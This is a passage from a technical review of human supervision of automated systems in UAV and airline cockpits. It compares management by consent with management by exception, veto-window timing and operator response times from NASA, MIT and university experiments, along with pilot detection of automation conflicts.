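During each session, new orders cancelled some targets, nominally two in the quieter session and three in the busier one. A red chat message and a sound announced each cancellation. The UAV's software did not act on the message, so under management by exception the UAV would fire unless the operator vetoed the strike or removed the target from the UAV's plan.

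Operators struck eight cancelled targets, one in the quieter session and seven in the busier one. The difference between the sessions was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but the difference between levels of support was not (p = 0.878). Manual operators made the most of these errors, followed by operators under management by exception, then those at the passive and active levels.

The summary of the Boeing report makes this sound worse, as it says that management by exception led to more "catastrophic events" in which a UAV destroyed a friendly target. According to the body of the report, headquarters had removed these targets from the plan, and nothing in the scenario made them friendly. The ranking also holds only against the passive and active levels. Cummings and Mitchell state that the differences between levels were not significant, although they still treat the pattern as evidence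 of automation bias.

Mitchell and colleagues reason that operators under management by exception understood the current situation best, yet hit more cancelled targets than operators at the passive and active levels, who had less automation. The operators under exception seem to have been content to let the computer arm and fire without checking each strike against the latest orders. The researchers add that these same operators readily changed the UAVs' routes, perhaps because they saw routes as their own job and firing as the computer's.

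This is plausible, but manual operators made the same mistake more often, and they had no automatic firing to trust. The Boeing report suggests that they erred because they kept to a fixed routine of checking the screen and because orders often arrived shortly before the strikes they cancelled. Late orders could also have caused errors under management by exception. Eight errors among 12 people are too few to separate the effect of late orders from that of misplaced trust.

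Operators' use of the veto is also evidence against a simple explanation based on complacency. In the exception sessions, operators correctly cancelled arming or firing 13 times as part of a change of plan. They used the veto box for only five of these and removed the target from the UAV's plan in the other eight, which took more steps but dealt with the problem before the countdown mattered. The timed veto in this design served mostly as a backup to the ordinary controls for changing the plan.

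Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may not be acceptable where a wrong automatic action could have severe consequences, as with weapons, but may suit reconnaissance. The expected-value argument leads to the same advice without relying on automation bias.

#### Why the active level does not test consent

The active level did worst in the busier session. Cummings and Mitchell compare it with the consent condition in the 2002 experiment by Ruff and colleagues, and treat its poor result as a finding against consent. The comparison is weak because the active level lacked the defining feature of consent. The software never proposed a strike that it would carry out once the operator approved, and operators armed and fired by hand, as they did at the manual and passive levels.

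The software looked for periods when several UAVs would need attention at once and suggested postponing the deadline for one of the targets. An operator who agreed still had to request the delay from a simulated headquarters, which could refuse. Approval was almost certain for requests made 15 minutes ahead and impossible for those made at the last moment. Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5, the usual level for management by consent, because they thought it too similar to the levels they did test. The MIT experiment therefore has a management-by-exception condition but no consent condition.

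Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, trace the active level's failure to its display, which had little to do with approval. The display dimmed the whole timeline except for the predicted busy periods, so operators concentrated on conflicts that might arise 15 minutes later and neglected what the UAVs were doing at the time. The predictions became less reliable the further ahead they reached, but the display did not show this. Following the advice could also create a new conflict elsewhere, so operators asked for one postponement after another. They performed much worse than operators with the plain timeline in busy sessions (p = 0.027) and about as well in quiet ones.

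The researchers then redesigned the display to show late arrivals as clearly as conflicts and to let the operator preview how a postponement would affect the rest of that UAV's schedule. Across their two experiments, advice about the immediate problem worked better than a picture of the whole schedule. A good consent interface would also need to show the effects of approving an action, since the operator can't give informed approval without knowing them.

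### Two experiments with the same task under both rules

A fairer comparison keeps the task, display and aid the same and changes only what happens when the operator does not respond. Reynolds and a later dissertation come close to this.

#### Fifteen seconds to check a photograph

Reynolds tested 24 students at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University: eight student pilots, eight student air traffic controllers and eight human factors students. Each flew one simulated mission under each rule, in random order. The aircraft followed a preset route and took pictures at 15 points. In each picture, software drew red boxes around the vehicles it classified as threats, and it was right 80% of the time. Participants could correct the boxes.

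Under management by consent, the software took no action on a picture until the participant accepted or rejected it. Under management by exception, it processed the picture after 15 seconds unless the participant dealt with it first. A hold button restarted the 15 seconds. Participants also had to identify intruding aircraft and respond when a status light changed colour.

| Average result | Consent | Exception |
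|---|---|---|
| Pictures processed correctly | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Time to process a picture | 3.5 s | 3.7 s |
| Time to deal with a status light | 8.4 s | 8.1 s |
| Time to deal with an intruder | 7.5 s | 6.9 s |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 37.8 | 38.6 |

None of these differences was significant, nor was the difference in situation awareness. The participants' backgrounds made more difference than the rule did. Student pilots, for example, rated their workload at 27 on average and student controllers at 46, although this difference fell just short of significance.

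People needed less than four seconds per picture and had 15, so the software can rarely have reached its timeout, which is why the rule mattered so little. With F so close to 1, the rule could matter only if management by exception made people judge less carefully.

Each mission had 15 pictures and the aid was right 80% of the time, so about three sets of boxes per mission were wrong. Participants got fewer than one picture wrong per mission on average, so they must have corrected at least three quarters of the aid's mistakes, and they did this equally well under both rules. A countdown does not seem to make people careless when the task is easy and there is plenty of time. However, the missions were short, and accuracy above 95% left little room for a difference to appear.

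#### An hour with four UAVs and nine tasks

In *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, Lin (2017) ran a much larger and harder comparison. Lin assigned 101 students, aged 19 on average, to management by consent or management by exception, and to a light or heavy load of extra tasks. The light load was about six tasks a minute and the heavy load was 14. After about an hour of training, each student supervised four simulated UAVs for an hour.

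The approval rule applied to two tasks. In the image task, participants counted the diamonds among about two dozen symbols and chose one of eight answers. In the weapon-release task, they looked at a blurred picture of tanks, decided whether the software had marked the hostile ones correctly, and then authorized or refused a release. In both tasks, the software recommended an answer that was right 80% of the time. Participants had 30 seconds for an image and 20 for a weapon release. If they did not respond in time, the software acted on its own recommendation under management by exception, but the system recorded a miss under management by consent.

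The rule made no significant difference to accuracy or to how participants rated their workload. It did affect how often they followed the software's recommendation (75.6% of cases under exception, 72.8% under consent) and how many items they left unopened (an average of 7.1 per task under exception, 5.1 under consent).

The difference in agreement may come from the scoring. Under consent, an item that timed out counted as a failure to follow the recommendation. The formula for exception has no such category, so timed-out items must have been either excluded or counted as agreement. If just under 4% of items timed out under consent, and the formula for exception excluded such items, the scoring would produce the whole gap even if participants judged the remaining items in the same way. This scoring difference also lowers the accuracy figure for consent, so participants may have been more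 accurate under consent on the items they answered, even though overall accuracy was equal.

If the gap is real, it gives a rough estimate of automation bias. When accuracy is equal in a task with two options, the extra agreement must split evenly between right and wrong recommendations. Per 100 recommendations, participants under management by exception would accept about 1.4 more of the 20 wrong ones, an increase of seven percentage points in the share of wrong recommendations accepted. In the previous section's illustration, which had more reliable software, management by exception kept its advantage until that increase reached 22.5 points. The seven-point estimate is fragile, because a real difference of one point in accuracy would change it by two or three points.

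The count of unopened items does not have this scoring problem, and it is the best evidence in these experiments that management by exception changes what people look at. It may not reflect misplaced trust, though, because a busy operator who knows that the software will supply an answer, and that it is usually right, has good reason to attend to something else. Lin similarly suggests that exception did not reduce workload because participants may have spent the time they saved on other tasks.

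Whether this is a sensible choice depends on how much harm mistakes do. When 80% of recommendations are correct, acting on them unchecked is worthwhile only if a wrong action does less than four times as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true of counting symbols, but it is hardly true of releasing a weapon. Yet participants left an average of 8.9 weapon-release items unopened, compared with 3.4 images. Under the heavy load, the number of unopened weapon-release items rose to 12.

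#### When the operator does worse than the aid

Participants in the weapon-release task were right 75.7% of the time, which is worse than they would have done by accepting every recommendation. They followed the recommendation in 72.9% of cases. From these two averages, and leaving timed-out items aside, it is possible to work out roughly what happened to 100 recommendations:

| | Participant accepted | Participant did not accept |
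|---|---|---|
| 80 right recommendations | 64 | 16 |
| 20 wrong recommendations | 9 | 11 |

Participants stopped slightly more than half of the wrong recommendations, but also stopped a fifth of the right ones. Their checks were worth having if a wrong decision does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good, which is likely for weapons decisions. Below that ratio, the checks would do more harm than good.

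The table also shows that the same participants accepted many wrong recommendations and rejected many right ones, so "automation bias" is too simple a name for how people use an imperfect aid. They followed the software's weapon-release advice less often under the heavy load (70.5% of cases) than under the light load (75.4%). Lin sees this as a failure to use automation when people need it most, although timed-out items under consent could again account for part of the drop. Participants who said they trusted the software did not follow its advice more often than others, so a questionnaire about trust would not have identified which operators needed watching.

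### Why the results conflict

The experiments gave the name "exception" to quite different arrangements:

| Experiment | People | What happened without a veto | Veto window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff and colleagues, 2002 | 12 | the software acted on its choice in a target search | not in later summaries | consent better |
| Mitchell and colleagues | 3 per level | the UAV armed or fired | up to 30 s | exception scored best, with no consent condition |
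| Reynolds | 24, under both rules | the software processed a picture | 15 s, with a hold button | no significant difference |
| Lin | about 50 per rule | the software submitted its answer | 20 or 30 s | equal accuracy, more items unopened under exception |

The length of the response window means little unless we know how long people need to answer. Fifteen seconds was ample for someone checking one picture at a time, but twenty was often too short for someone handling 14 tasks a minute. A NASA experiment described in the next section allowed only five. An experiment with few unanswered proposals should find little difference between management by consent and management by exception, while a busier one could favour either rule. The measurements by Reynolds and by Ruff and colleagues may therefore both be correct.

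Operators also had to catch different kinds of mistake. In the two student experiments, they could find the evidence against a bad recommendation by looking carefully at the picture. In the MIT experiment, the only evidence was a cancellation order in another window, which the operator had to connect with the right UAV before the strike. An operator can be good at the first kind of check and still fail at the second. Software that read the cancellation order could also have prevented the MIT mistakes by withdrawing the strike without a veto.

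The studies also weighted errors differently. Ordinary accuracy scores weight wrong acceptances and wrong refusals equally. In the MIT score, the penalty for a wrong strike equalled the value of an average target. Both scoring methods favour acting, and a researcher who gave wrong actions ten times the weight could reach the opposite conclusion from the same data. That reanalysis would require separate counts of the two kinds of error, which Lin recorded but combined into overall accuracy and agreement.

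Small samples make these problems worse. Suppose that operators accept 43% of wrong proposals under consent and 50% under exception, a gap about as large as the one estimated above. By a standard calculation, an experimenter would need about 800 wrong proposals under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every decision were independent. Reynolds had about 70 under each rule. In the MIT experiment, the three operators under exception faced about 15 cancelled targets between them. If the aid were right 95% of the time, an experimenter would need 16,000 proposals under each rule to get 800 wrong ones.

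Experimenters can reduce that number by making the aid worse, as the two student experiments did with their 80% aids, but people adjust to how reliable an aid is. Lin cites an earlier UAV simulation in which operators spent longer looking at an automated task when the automation was less reliable. An operator who has seen the software make several mistakes in an hour is likely to check the next proposal more carefully than one who has not seen a mistake for weeks.

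## How long operators take to answer

To set a veto window, a designer needs to know how long operators take to answer and how much that time varies. Most of the measurements come from NASA simulations in which UAV pilots had to avoid other aircraft. A slow answer is dangerous in that task because the aircraft keep getting closer to each other. The *A18 Final Report* (2021) from ASSURE, a research alliance that works for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes simulations in which the time needed to start a manoeuvre and the UAV's speed both strongly affected whether the UAV kept a safe distance.

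### The parts of a response

The operator has to notice the request, understand it, decide what to do and enter an answer. The radio link then has to carry the answer to the aircraft. The link also delays the request, so a countdown that runs on board starts before the operator sees the request.

Researchers can't directly time how long a pilot spends understanding and deciding, so NASA's researchers split the response at the moment the pilot first touches the controls. Fern (2016), in *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability*, calls the time before that moment the initial response time, which covers noticing, understanding and at least some of the deciding. The initial edit time runs from the first touch until the pilot sends the first command.

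Monk, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance during UAS*, timed 15 pilots flying a simulated MQ-9 Reaper, a large military UAV. In the most urgent encounters, where another aircraft would come too close within 15 or 25 seconds, pilots with the full set of warnings took an average of 3.05 seconds to start entering a manoeuvre and another 5.01 seconds to enter and send it. Data entry therefore took up more than half of the 8.06-second response. Kenny and Fern, in *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, put the delay on a satellite link at up to two seconds, so a real aircraft might not receive the command until about ten seconds after the alert.

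A better interface can shorten the time operators take to enter a response without shortening the time they take to decide on it. Fern describes a simulation with four traffic displays, two of which loaded a recommended manoeuvre into the controls. With those two, pilots took an average of 2.2 and 3.3 seconds to make the input, compared with 7.7 and 8.8 seconds with the others. The time they took to start was between 6.5 and 8.5 seconds on all four displays.

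### Five seconds to accept or reject

Kenny and Fern, at NASA's Ames Research Center, ran the experiment that comes closest to timing management by exception on a UAV. Six licensed pilots, none of whom reported UAV experience, each controlled one simulated aircraft in the crowded airspace around Los Angeles. They followed a route, talked to air traffic control and responded to TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. Its resolution advisories are instructions to climb or descend, and a pilot on board should respond to one within five seconds.

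Each pilot flew four 45-minute missions with different controls. In one mission the UAV followed the advisories by itself and the pilot did not have to answer. The other three gave these averages:

| Control | What the pilot did | Response time | Advisories answered | Advisories complied with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | selected the next waypoint, typed a new altitude and committed the change | 10.75 s | 86% | 74% |
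| Quick edit | set a new altitude on a control page, which applied it to the next waypoint | 12.20 s | 74% | 64% |
| Management by exception | pressed Accept or Reject in a box; after 5 s without an answer, the UAV changed altitude | 3.45 s | 96% | 90% |

Pilots were significantly faster and complied significantly more often when using the box than when using either of the other controls. The share of advisories they answered did not differ significantly. The quick-edit control was designed to be faster than the manual one, but pilots took a second and a half longer with it on average. With so few pilots, that difference could easily be chance.

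Kenny and Fern conclude that UAV operators need some automation to respond to collision alerts in time. The figures support that, but they don't show that management by exception made the pilots fast. The management-by-exception box closed after five seconds, so its average could not include slower answers, while the averages for the other two controls did. It also needed only one click, while the manual control needed several steps. The experiment did not include a consent box with the same two buttons, which might have been just as quick.

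The cut-off probably removed few answers. Pilots responded to 96% of the advisories in the box, so if a timeout counts as no response, only about 4% timed out. Kenny and Fern suggest that timeouts may have raised the compliance figure, because the software followed the advisory when the pilot didn't answer in time. If so, the pilots themselves accepted only about 86% of the advisories and rejected about 10%. Across the three controls, their reasons for not complying included believing that no collision would occur, preferring to turn instead, and accidentally typing the wrong altitude. The box prevented typing errors regardless of the approval rule.

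The sample of six pilots is also small, and the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests fit seven pilots, so the paper contains at least one reporting error.

A two-second link delay raises the average answer time from 3.45 to 5.45 seconds, which is over the standard. If the five-second countdown ran on the aircraft, the pilot would have only three seconds to veto, and the average answer would arrive after the UAV had begun to climb or descend. If it ran at the control station, the pilot would have the full five seconds, but if the pilot did not answer, the manoeuvre could start as late as seven seconds after the advisory.

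### The same speed under consent

*ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020) describes a later NASA simulation that tested ACAS Xu, a newer collision-avoidance system designed for large UAVs. The system can issue advisories to turn as well as to climb or descend. The pilot had five seconds to respond to a first advisory and 2.5 seconds to respond to each update.

In a preliminary test, pilots who entered the manoeuvre themselves could not meet these limits. They took an average of 4.5 seconds for a climb or descent, 7.4 for a turn and 9.1 for both at once. The researchers therefore made the control station fill in the new heading or vertical speed, so the pilot only had to click Send. This is management by consent, because the UAV did not manoeuvre until the pilot clicked.

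With this change, 16 active-duty UAV pilots answered first advisories in 2.89 seconds on average, and in under five seconds 97% of the time. The average includes the slow answers because the station kept waiting after five seconds. It is slightly shorter than the 3.45 seconds in Kenny and Fern's exception box, but these pilots had more UAV experience, so the difference does not show that consent is faster. One-click consent can clearly meet a five-second standard, however. The case for exception then depends on the remaining 3% of advisories, which would otherwise go unanswered until it was too late.

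Updates were harder to answer. An advisory to turn typically went through four or five target headings, at least five seconds apart. Pilots answered updates in 2.68 seconds on average, and 70% of their answers met the 2.5-second limit. They followed 88% to 98% of the first instructions to turn but only 51% of the later ones, and many explained that they were already turning that way. People learn that they can ignore a request that repeats every few seconds, and under management by exception each ignored update would take effect.

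Pilots on board, who have no link delay, also met the standard. In *Assessing Helicopter Pilots’ Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance with ACAS* (Rorie, Smith and colleagues, 2023), six helicopter pilots in a moving simulator consistently responded to resolution advisories in under five seconds.

### When the pilot has to choose the manoeuvre

A resolution advisory specifies the manoeuvre the pilot should make. A detect-and-avoid system gives earlier alerts and usually leaves the choice to the pilot, while its display marks unsafe headings and altitudes. A caution alert means the pilot must manoeuvre but has time to consult an air traffic controller first, whereas a warning alert means the pilot must manoeuvre at once.

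In the full-length missions that Fern reports, pilots sent their first command 7.7 to 10.4 seconds after a warning and 18 to 27 seconds after a caution, depending on the display. Shively and Fern (2016), in *NASA UAS Integration Into the NAS Project Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations*, instead measure the time to the pilot's last command, including any corrections. By that measure, pilots took an average of 14 seconds after a warning and 24 after a caution. For planning, Shively and Fern allow about 15 seconds for a warning and 25 for a caution, and attribute the extra ten seconds to talking to the controller.

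The wording and colour of an alert also change the response. In the 2018 experiment by Monk and colleagues, one group saw only caution alerts, even when the other aircraft was seconds away from coming too close. Those pilots took 12.64 seconds to send a command, compared with 8.06 seconds for the group with full warnings. They tried to contact the controller first in 76% of the urgent encounters, against 12% in the other group, and lost the required separation in 47% of encounters, against 15.5%. Both groups had the same time available, but the caution-only group did not know how little it was, so a request for approval should show its deadline.

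Short laboratory tests can make people look much faster than they would be at work. Shively and Fern also report a test of brief encounters in which pilots answered cautions in 9.4 seconds and warnings in 7.4, compared with 24 and 14 seconds in the full missions. Fern explains that pilots answer quickly in such tests because they make their requests to a researcher sitting beside them instead of waiting for a gap on a busy radio frequency, have no other duties, and face one encounter after another, so they know an alert is coming. A veto window based on this kind of test would be too short.

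### One pilot with several aircraft

In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues had 15 active-duty pilots respond to the same kinds of alert while controlling one, three or five UAVs. The pilots took an average of 12.1 seconds to respond with one UAV, 15.0 with three and 15.2 with five. When only one UAV was under threat, the number of UAVs made no significant difference.

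The traffic display showed threats from one UAV's point of view at a time. When two UAVs had alerts at once, pilots usually dealt first with the UAV whose view was displayed, in about 17 seconds. They took about 30 seconds to respond for the other, roughly the time for two responses in a row. Sometimes they did not realize the second aircraft was in danger until its alert became more urgent. A 20-second window would have been long enough for most single warnings but too short for the second of two cautions.

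The pilots still kept the required separation in all but three of 265 encounters. They did much worse at noticing things without an alert. Each UAV had to circle over a target for four or five minutes, which the pilot timed with an on-screen stopwatch, and then move on. On average, the aircraft circled 16 seconds too long when the pilot had one UAV, 76 seconds with three and 214 seconds with five. These delays resemble the long waits from lost awareness that Cummings and Mitchell found. Operators can take minutes to notice something without an alert, but a sound and a visible message can cut that to seconds.

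Finding the right aircraft on the screen is a small part of the delay. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness While Controlling*, tracked the eyes of five military helicopter pilots as they assigned tasks to two to seven UAVs. The pilots occasionally received a message to look at a particular UAV. The median time from looking away from the message to fixating on the UAV was 0.48 seconds with two UAVs, 0.80 with three and 0.67 with seven. The differences were not statistically significant, and some conditions had only six or seven measurements. These times also exclude how long a pilot busy with something else would take to notice the message.

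Other recent work on supervising several drones contains little about response times. In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures of Uncrewed Aerial*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed ten drone operators videos of six or 12 delivery drones and asked which tasks they would leave to automation, but did not measure how fast the operators could step in. According to the trade news site DroneLife, a working group that met at NASA's Langley centre in July 2025 found that communication demands affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did. That fits the ten seconds that talking to a controller adds. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) reviewed about 100 papers on supervising several drones and found no field studies of missions like those companies plan to fly. Most participants in the experiments it reviewed were not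 certified drone pilots.

### Judging a picture or a target

The response times above are for avoiding other aircraft and do not apply to decisions about imagery. A pilot who receives an instruction to climb is trained to follow it and needs no further evidence. An operator who must approve a strike has to check what the picture shows and whether the order is still in force, and the second check may require opening another window or calling someone else.

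Few studies have measured how long such judgements take. Reynolds's average of under four seconds comes from students checking easy photographs, and Lin's participants left many weapon-release requests unopened. In the NASA experiment with several UAVs, pilots searched camera images for a crashed aircraft or a traffic accident, but Monk and colleagues did not report how long the searches took. None of these studies gives a distribution of response times for experienced operators identifying real targets. The 2.9 seconds measured in the one-click consent test is mostly the time it takes to click, so a designer who used that figure for a weapon would allow almost no time for checking the target.

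### Setting a window from a distribution

Suppose that a design team has timed operators and found a median response of 10 seconds. Response times usually have a long tail, because nobody can answer in less than zero seconds but a distracted person can take a minute. A lognormal distribution has this shape: the logarithm of the response time follows the ordinary bell curve. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ, the share of operators who answer within w seconds is

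share = Φ[ln(w/10)/σ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.6, an invented but reasonable value, the formula gives the middle column below. The last column subtracts a total link delay of two seconds from the time the operator has.

| Veto window | Answered in time | Answered in time with a 2 s link delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 12% | 2% |
| 12 s | 62% | 50% |
| 20 s | 88% | 84% |
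| 27 s | 95% | 94% |
| 30 s | 97% | 96% |
| 40 s | 99% | 99% |

The mean of this distribution is 12 seconds. If a team set the window to the mean, it would miss the slowest 38 in 100 answers. Covering 95% of answers takes about 27 seconds, more than twice the mean, and covering 99% takes another 13 seconds.

In the ACAS Xu simulation, when the UAV could detect another aircraft only by radar, the caution alert lasted about 16 seconds on average before it became a resolution advisory. Pilots took an average of 17.8 seconds to respond to cautions about aircraft that broadcast their position, which the UAV could detect much further away. For radar-only aircraft, the time available was therefore close to the average response time, and the alert escalated before the pilot could manoeuvre in 37 of 65 cases (57%).

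For radar-only cautions, the researchers could average only the responses that came before the alert escalated. That average was 12.8 seconds, which makes the pilots look five seconds faster in these encounters. Any time limit in a test lowers the average by excluding slower responses. If the operators in the table had only five seconds to answer, the average of the answers that arrived would be 3.8 seconds, even though the true mean is 12. Kenny and Fern's average of 3.45 seconds is more trustworthy than that because so few answers were missing, but a reader could not tell this from the average alone.

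The spread of response times matters as much as the median. With the same median of 10 seconds but σ = 1, the window needed to capture 95% of answers grows from 27 seconds to 52. Most of the NASA studies report means without upper percentiles, which gives a rough idea of how long people take but is not enough to set a window. The 97% figure for one-click consent is an exception. If those response times were lognormal, a two-second link delay would reduce the share of answers that reach the aircraft within five seconds from 97% to about 60%.

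Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, advise testing a broad range of assumptions about the remote pilot. Under some assumptions, they found encounters in which two simulated UAVs kept manoeuvring back and forth and could not get past each other.

Sometimes the situation fixes the window, and the designer can only calculate what share of answers will arrive in time. The UAV in the opening example has 20 seconds before it must turn away from the radar. With the distribution above and a two-second link delay, 84% of answers would arrive in time. Reaching 95% would require a window of about 29 seconds, so the software would have to propose the detour nine seconds sooner, when the UAV was 450 metres further from the threat. A longer-range sensor can provide that time. NASA (2020) approached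 radar requirements this way. In its simulations, most losses of separation came with less than 25 seconds of warning. To guarantee 25 seconds in the cases tested, the radar had to detect other aircraft at 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 kilometres).

These calculations assume that the operator is free when the request arrives. Any time that the request spends in a queue comes on top.

### Answers that come in time but without thought

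A longer window lets more people answer, and it also lets them check more before answering. One of the displays in Fern's white paper had a tool for testing a manoeuvre before sending it. Pilots with this tool took an average of 20.7 seconds to touch the controls after a caution, but 4.8 seconds after a warning, when they had less time. Across all the displays, pilots obtained a controller's approval before manoeuvring in 65% of cautions but only 23% of warnings.

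Skipping checks to answer faster is right when a collision is imminent, but for a weapon release, those checks are the reason for asking a person. If an experiment halved the response window and operators still answered 95% of requests, that would not show that the shorter window was adequate, because they might have kept up by no longer looking at the evidence.

Prompt answers were often wrong in the NASA simulations too. In Monk and colleagues' 2018 study, pilots were responsible for about 80 losses of separation, and slow responses caused only two of them. In 60, the pilot called the controller when there was no time to do so. In 19, the pilot had enough time but chose a manoeuvre that did not work. Most of those 19 came from two pilots who kept climbing or descending although the aircraft could not change height fast enough. In the ACAS Xu simulation, nine losses of separation followed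 a caution about a position-broadcasting aircraft. Six of them happened because the display showed an unsafe climb or descent as safe.

People can quickly reject bad advice if the reason to reject it is obvious. In a study by Rorie and colleagues, helicopter pilots failed to comply fully with 40% of resolution advisories in one hovering condition, largely because they were told to descend when already close to the ground. A pilot on board can see the ground through the windscreen, but a UAV operator may have to search another screen for equivalent evidence.

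Under management by exception, only the vetoes have to arrive in time, and they may be slower than acceptances because the operator has to find something wrong. Suppose that 95% of answers are acceptances with a median of 3 seconds and 5% are vetoes with a median of 10 seconds, both with σ = 0.6. A 10-second window would include 95% of all answers but only half of the vetoes. The window would look adequate in the overall test data, but half of the proposals that an operator wanted to stop would go ahead. To find the right window, a team has to include wrong proposals in its tests and time the correct vetoes separately.

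## What airline pilots prefer and what they miss when asked to consent

An operator can look at a proposal, answer in time and still approve something they would have refused if they had understood it. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested how well airline pilots avoid this mistake. The case for management by consent assumes that people know what they are approving. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of phrases such as "human in the loop", gives the usual reasoning that consent requires the pilot's involvement, and hence some awareness.

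### Why pilots prefer to be asked

The same two researchers had earlier surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical.

The expected-value comparison supports only part of this shift. A wrong action usually does less harm in a less critical task, which favours management by exception. But high workload and time pressure mainly increase the number of unanswered requests, which widens the advantage of whichever rule was already better. A pilot too busy to check a dangerous action has more reason to want management by consent, even if answering the request is a nuisance.

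In a related exercise, pilots ranked five designs across 15 scenarios. Scenarios tie preferences to particular situations, which a general question about automation cannot do. But pilots who rank designs are still predicting how they would work with them, and may not know what they would overlook.

The survey gives some reason to doubt those predictions, since 78.2% of the pilots said that automation had surprised them at some point, though this figure does not show how often surprises happen. Many also said that automation was too easy to override, too difficult, or both. Olson adds that more than 75% of the override problems pilots reported involved reprogramming the automation, not taking manual control. A UAV operator could have the same trouble, because after pressing Reject to stop a bad detour, the operator may have to build a better one before the aircraft reaches the radar.

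### Eight descents with a hidden conflict

In the experiment, 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents in a simulator. Air traffic control sent them clearances (instructions or permission to fly a certain route or altitude) by data link instead of voice. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot refuse the clearance or step in.

Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish conflicts over the goal from conflicts over its implementation. The first two rows below show goal conflicts, where something is wrong with the instruction. The other three show implementation conflicts, where the instruction is acceptable but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect. The UAV examples are invented.

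| Conflict | What is wrong | UAV example |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | the instruction breaks another constraint or a regulation | the detour crosses a no-fly zone |
| Impossible goal | the instruction does not fit the aircraft's current state | the UAV receives an order to "descend" to an altitude above it |
| Less than expected | the automation leaves part of the job undone | the route changes, but the later arrival times do not |
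| More than expected | the automation makes an additional change | the new route also drops a photograph from the mission |
| Not as expected | the automation does the job in an unwanted way | the detour passes on the side nearer a town |

The researchers also varied the time pressure, whether the display used text or graphics, and whether the system loaded the clearance into the aircraft's computers automatically.

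Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They were particularly bad at detecting conflicts in implementation, and were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected.

The experiment used only eight scenarios to cover five kinds of conflict, so some of the difference between the kinds may come from one or two difficult descents. It shows that consent can fail with trained professionals, but it had no management-by-exception condition, so it does not show that a timed veto would have done better. A pilot with a veto would have had to notice the same conflicts, and they would have gone through unless the pilot objected.

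### A runway change that deletes altitude limits

One example of automation doing too much comes from the flight management computer of the Boeing 757 and many other Boeing aircraft. Olson describes how it can catch out a pilot who enters everything correctly:

1. The crew has programmed a descent to one of two parallel runways. The program includes altitude limits that air traffic control expects the aircraft to meet on the way down.
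2. The controller moves the landing to the other runway. The aircraft only has to shift sideways, and the altitude limits still apply.
3. The pilot enters the new runway. The computer changes it and also deletes all the altitude limits.
4. The pilot checks that the new runway is correct, which it is, and has no reason to look for a change in the altitudes.
5. The aircraft continues its descent without the limits and misses an altitude that the controller assigned.

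The designers deliberately had the computer delete the limits because a change of runway often means landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old limits wrong. The computer has no way to find out from the pilot which kind of change is intended, so the designers had to guess. They assumed a reversal, which means the limits are wrongly deleted when the pilot is only making a sidestep. Olson reports that pilots often do not realize the limits have gone.

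*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) contrasts artificial intelligence that recommends targets with conventional software that plans flights. It treats human review of the flight plans as mainly a check that the software has calculated correctly, because the logic is transparent and the results are reproducible. The Boeing example is hard to reconcile with this view. The computer's logic is also reproducible, and a tester with the specification could predict the deletion every time, but a pilot in the middle of a descent would have to remember the rule and recognize that it applied.

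### Why the pilots did not see the conflicts

According to Olson and Sarter, the failures occurred because pilots had trouble predicting what the automation would do and got poor feedback about what it was doing, and each problem made the other worse.

Pilots once scanned all their instruments in a regular pattern. According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits tend instead to check particular readings to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This probably explains why changes they didn't request are so hard to catch. If the automation does less than the pilot asked, the shortfall shows up where the pilot is already looking, but an extra change can appear anywhere, including on a page the pilot has no reason to open.

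The flight management computer makes such a change harder to find because it shows only a small part of its data at a time. The pilot has to realize that a piece of information matters, remember which page holds it and then recognize the error. Pilots often fail even at the last step. This research included the pilots mentioned earlier who missed an error on a cluttered page.

Time pressure weakens each step. Olson cites a review that found that hurried people use less of the available information and tend to stick with one strategy. The crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows how this can happen. The crew had accepted an unexpected straight-in approach, which left them short of time. They meant to fly to a point called Rozo but entered only "R", which the computer matched to a radio beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft began to turn almost all the way round, and the crew did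 not notice for nearly a minute. The computer had no way to flag an instruction to fly away from the destination airport, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current aircraft type were the least likely to notice when the automated data-link system behaved inappropriately, so detection did not improve steadily with experience. Olson suggests that these pilots had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet seen enough of the system's behaviour to make up for it.

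Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, the dissertation behind the experiment, found that poor detection was associated with high trust in air traffic control, as one might expect, but also with low trust in the automation. Automation bias would predict the opposite of the second result. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation use it less and so know less about how it behaves, but that is a guess. Whatever the reason, telling operators to be suspicious of the software may not help them find its mistakes.

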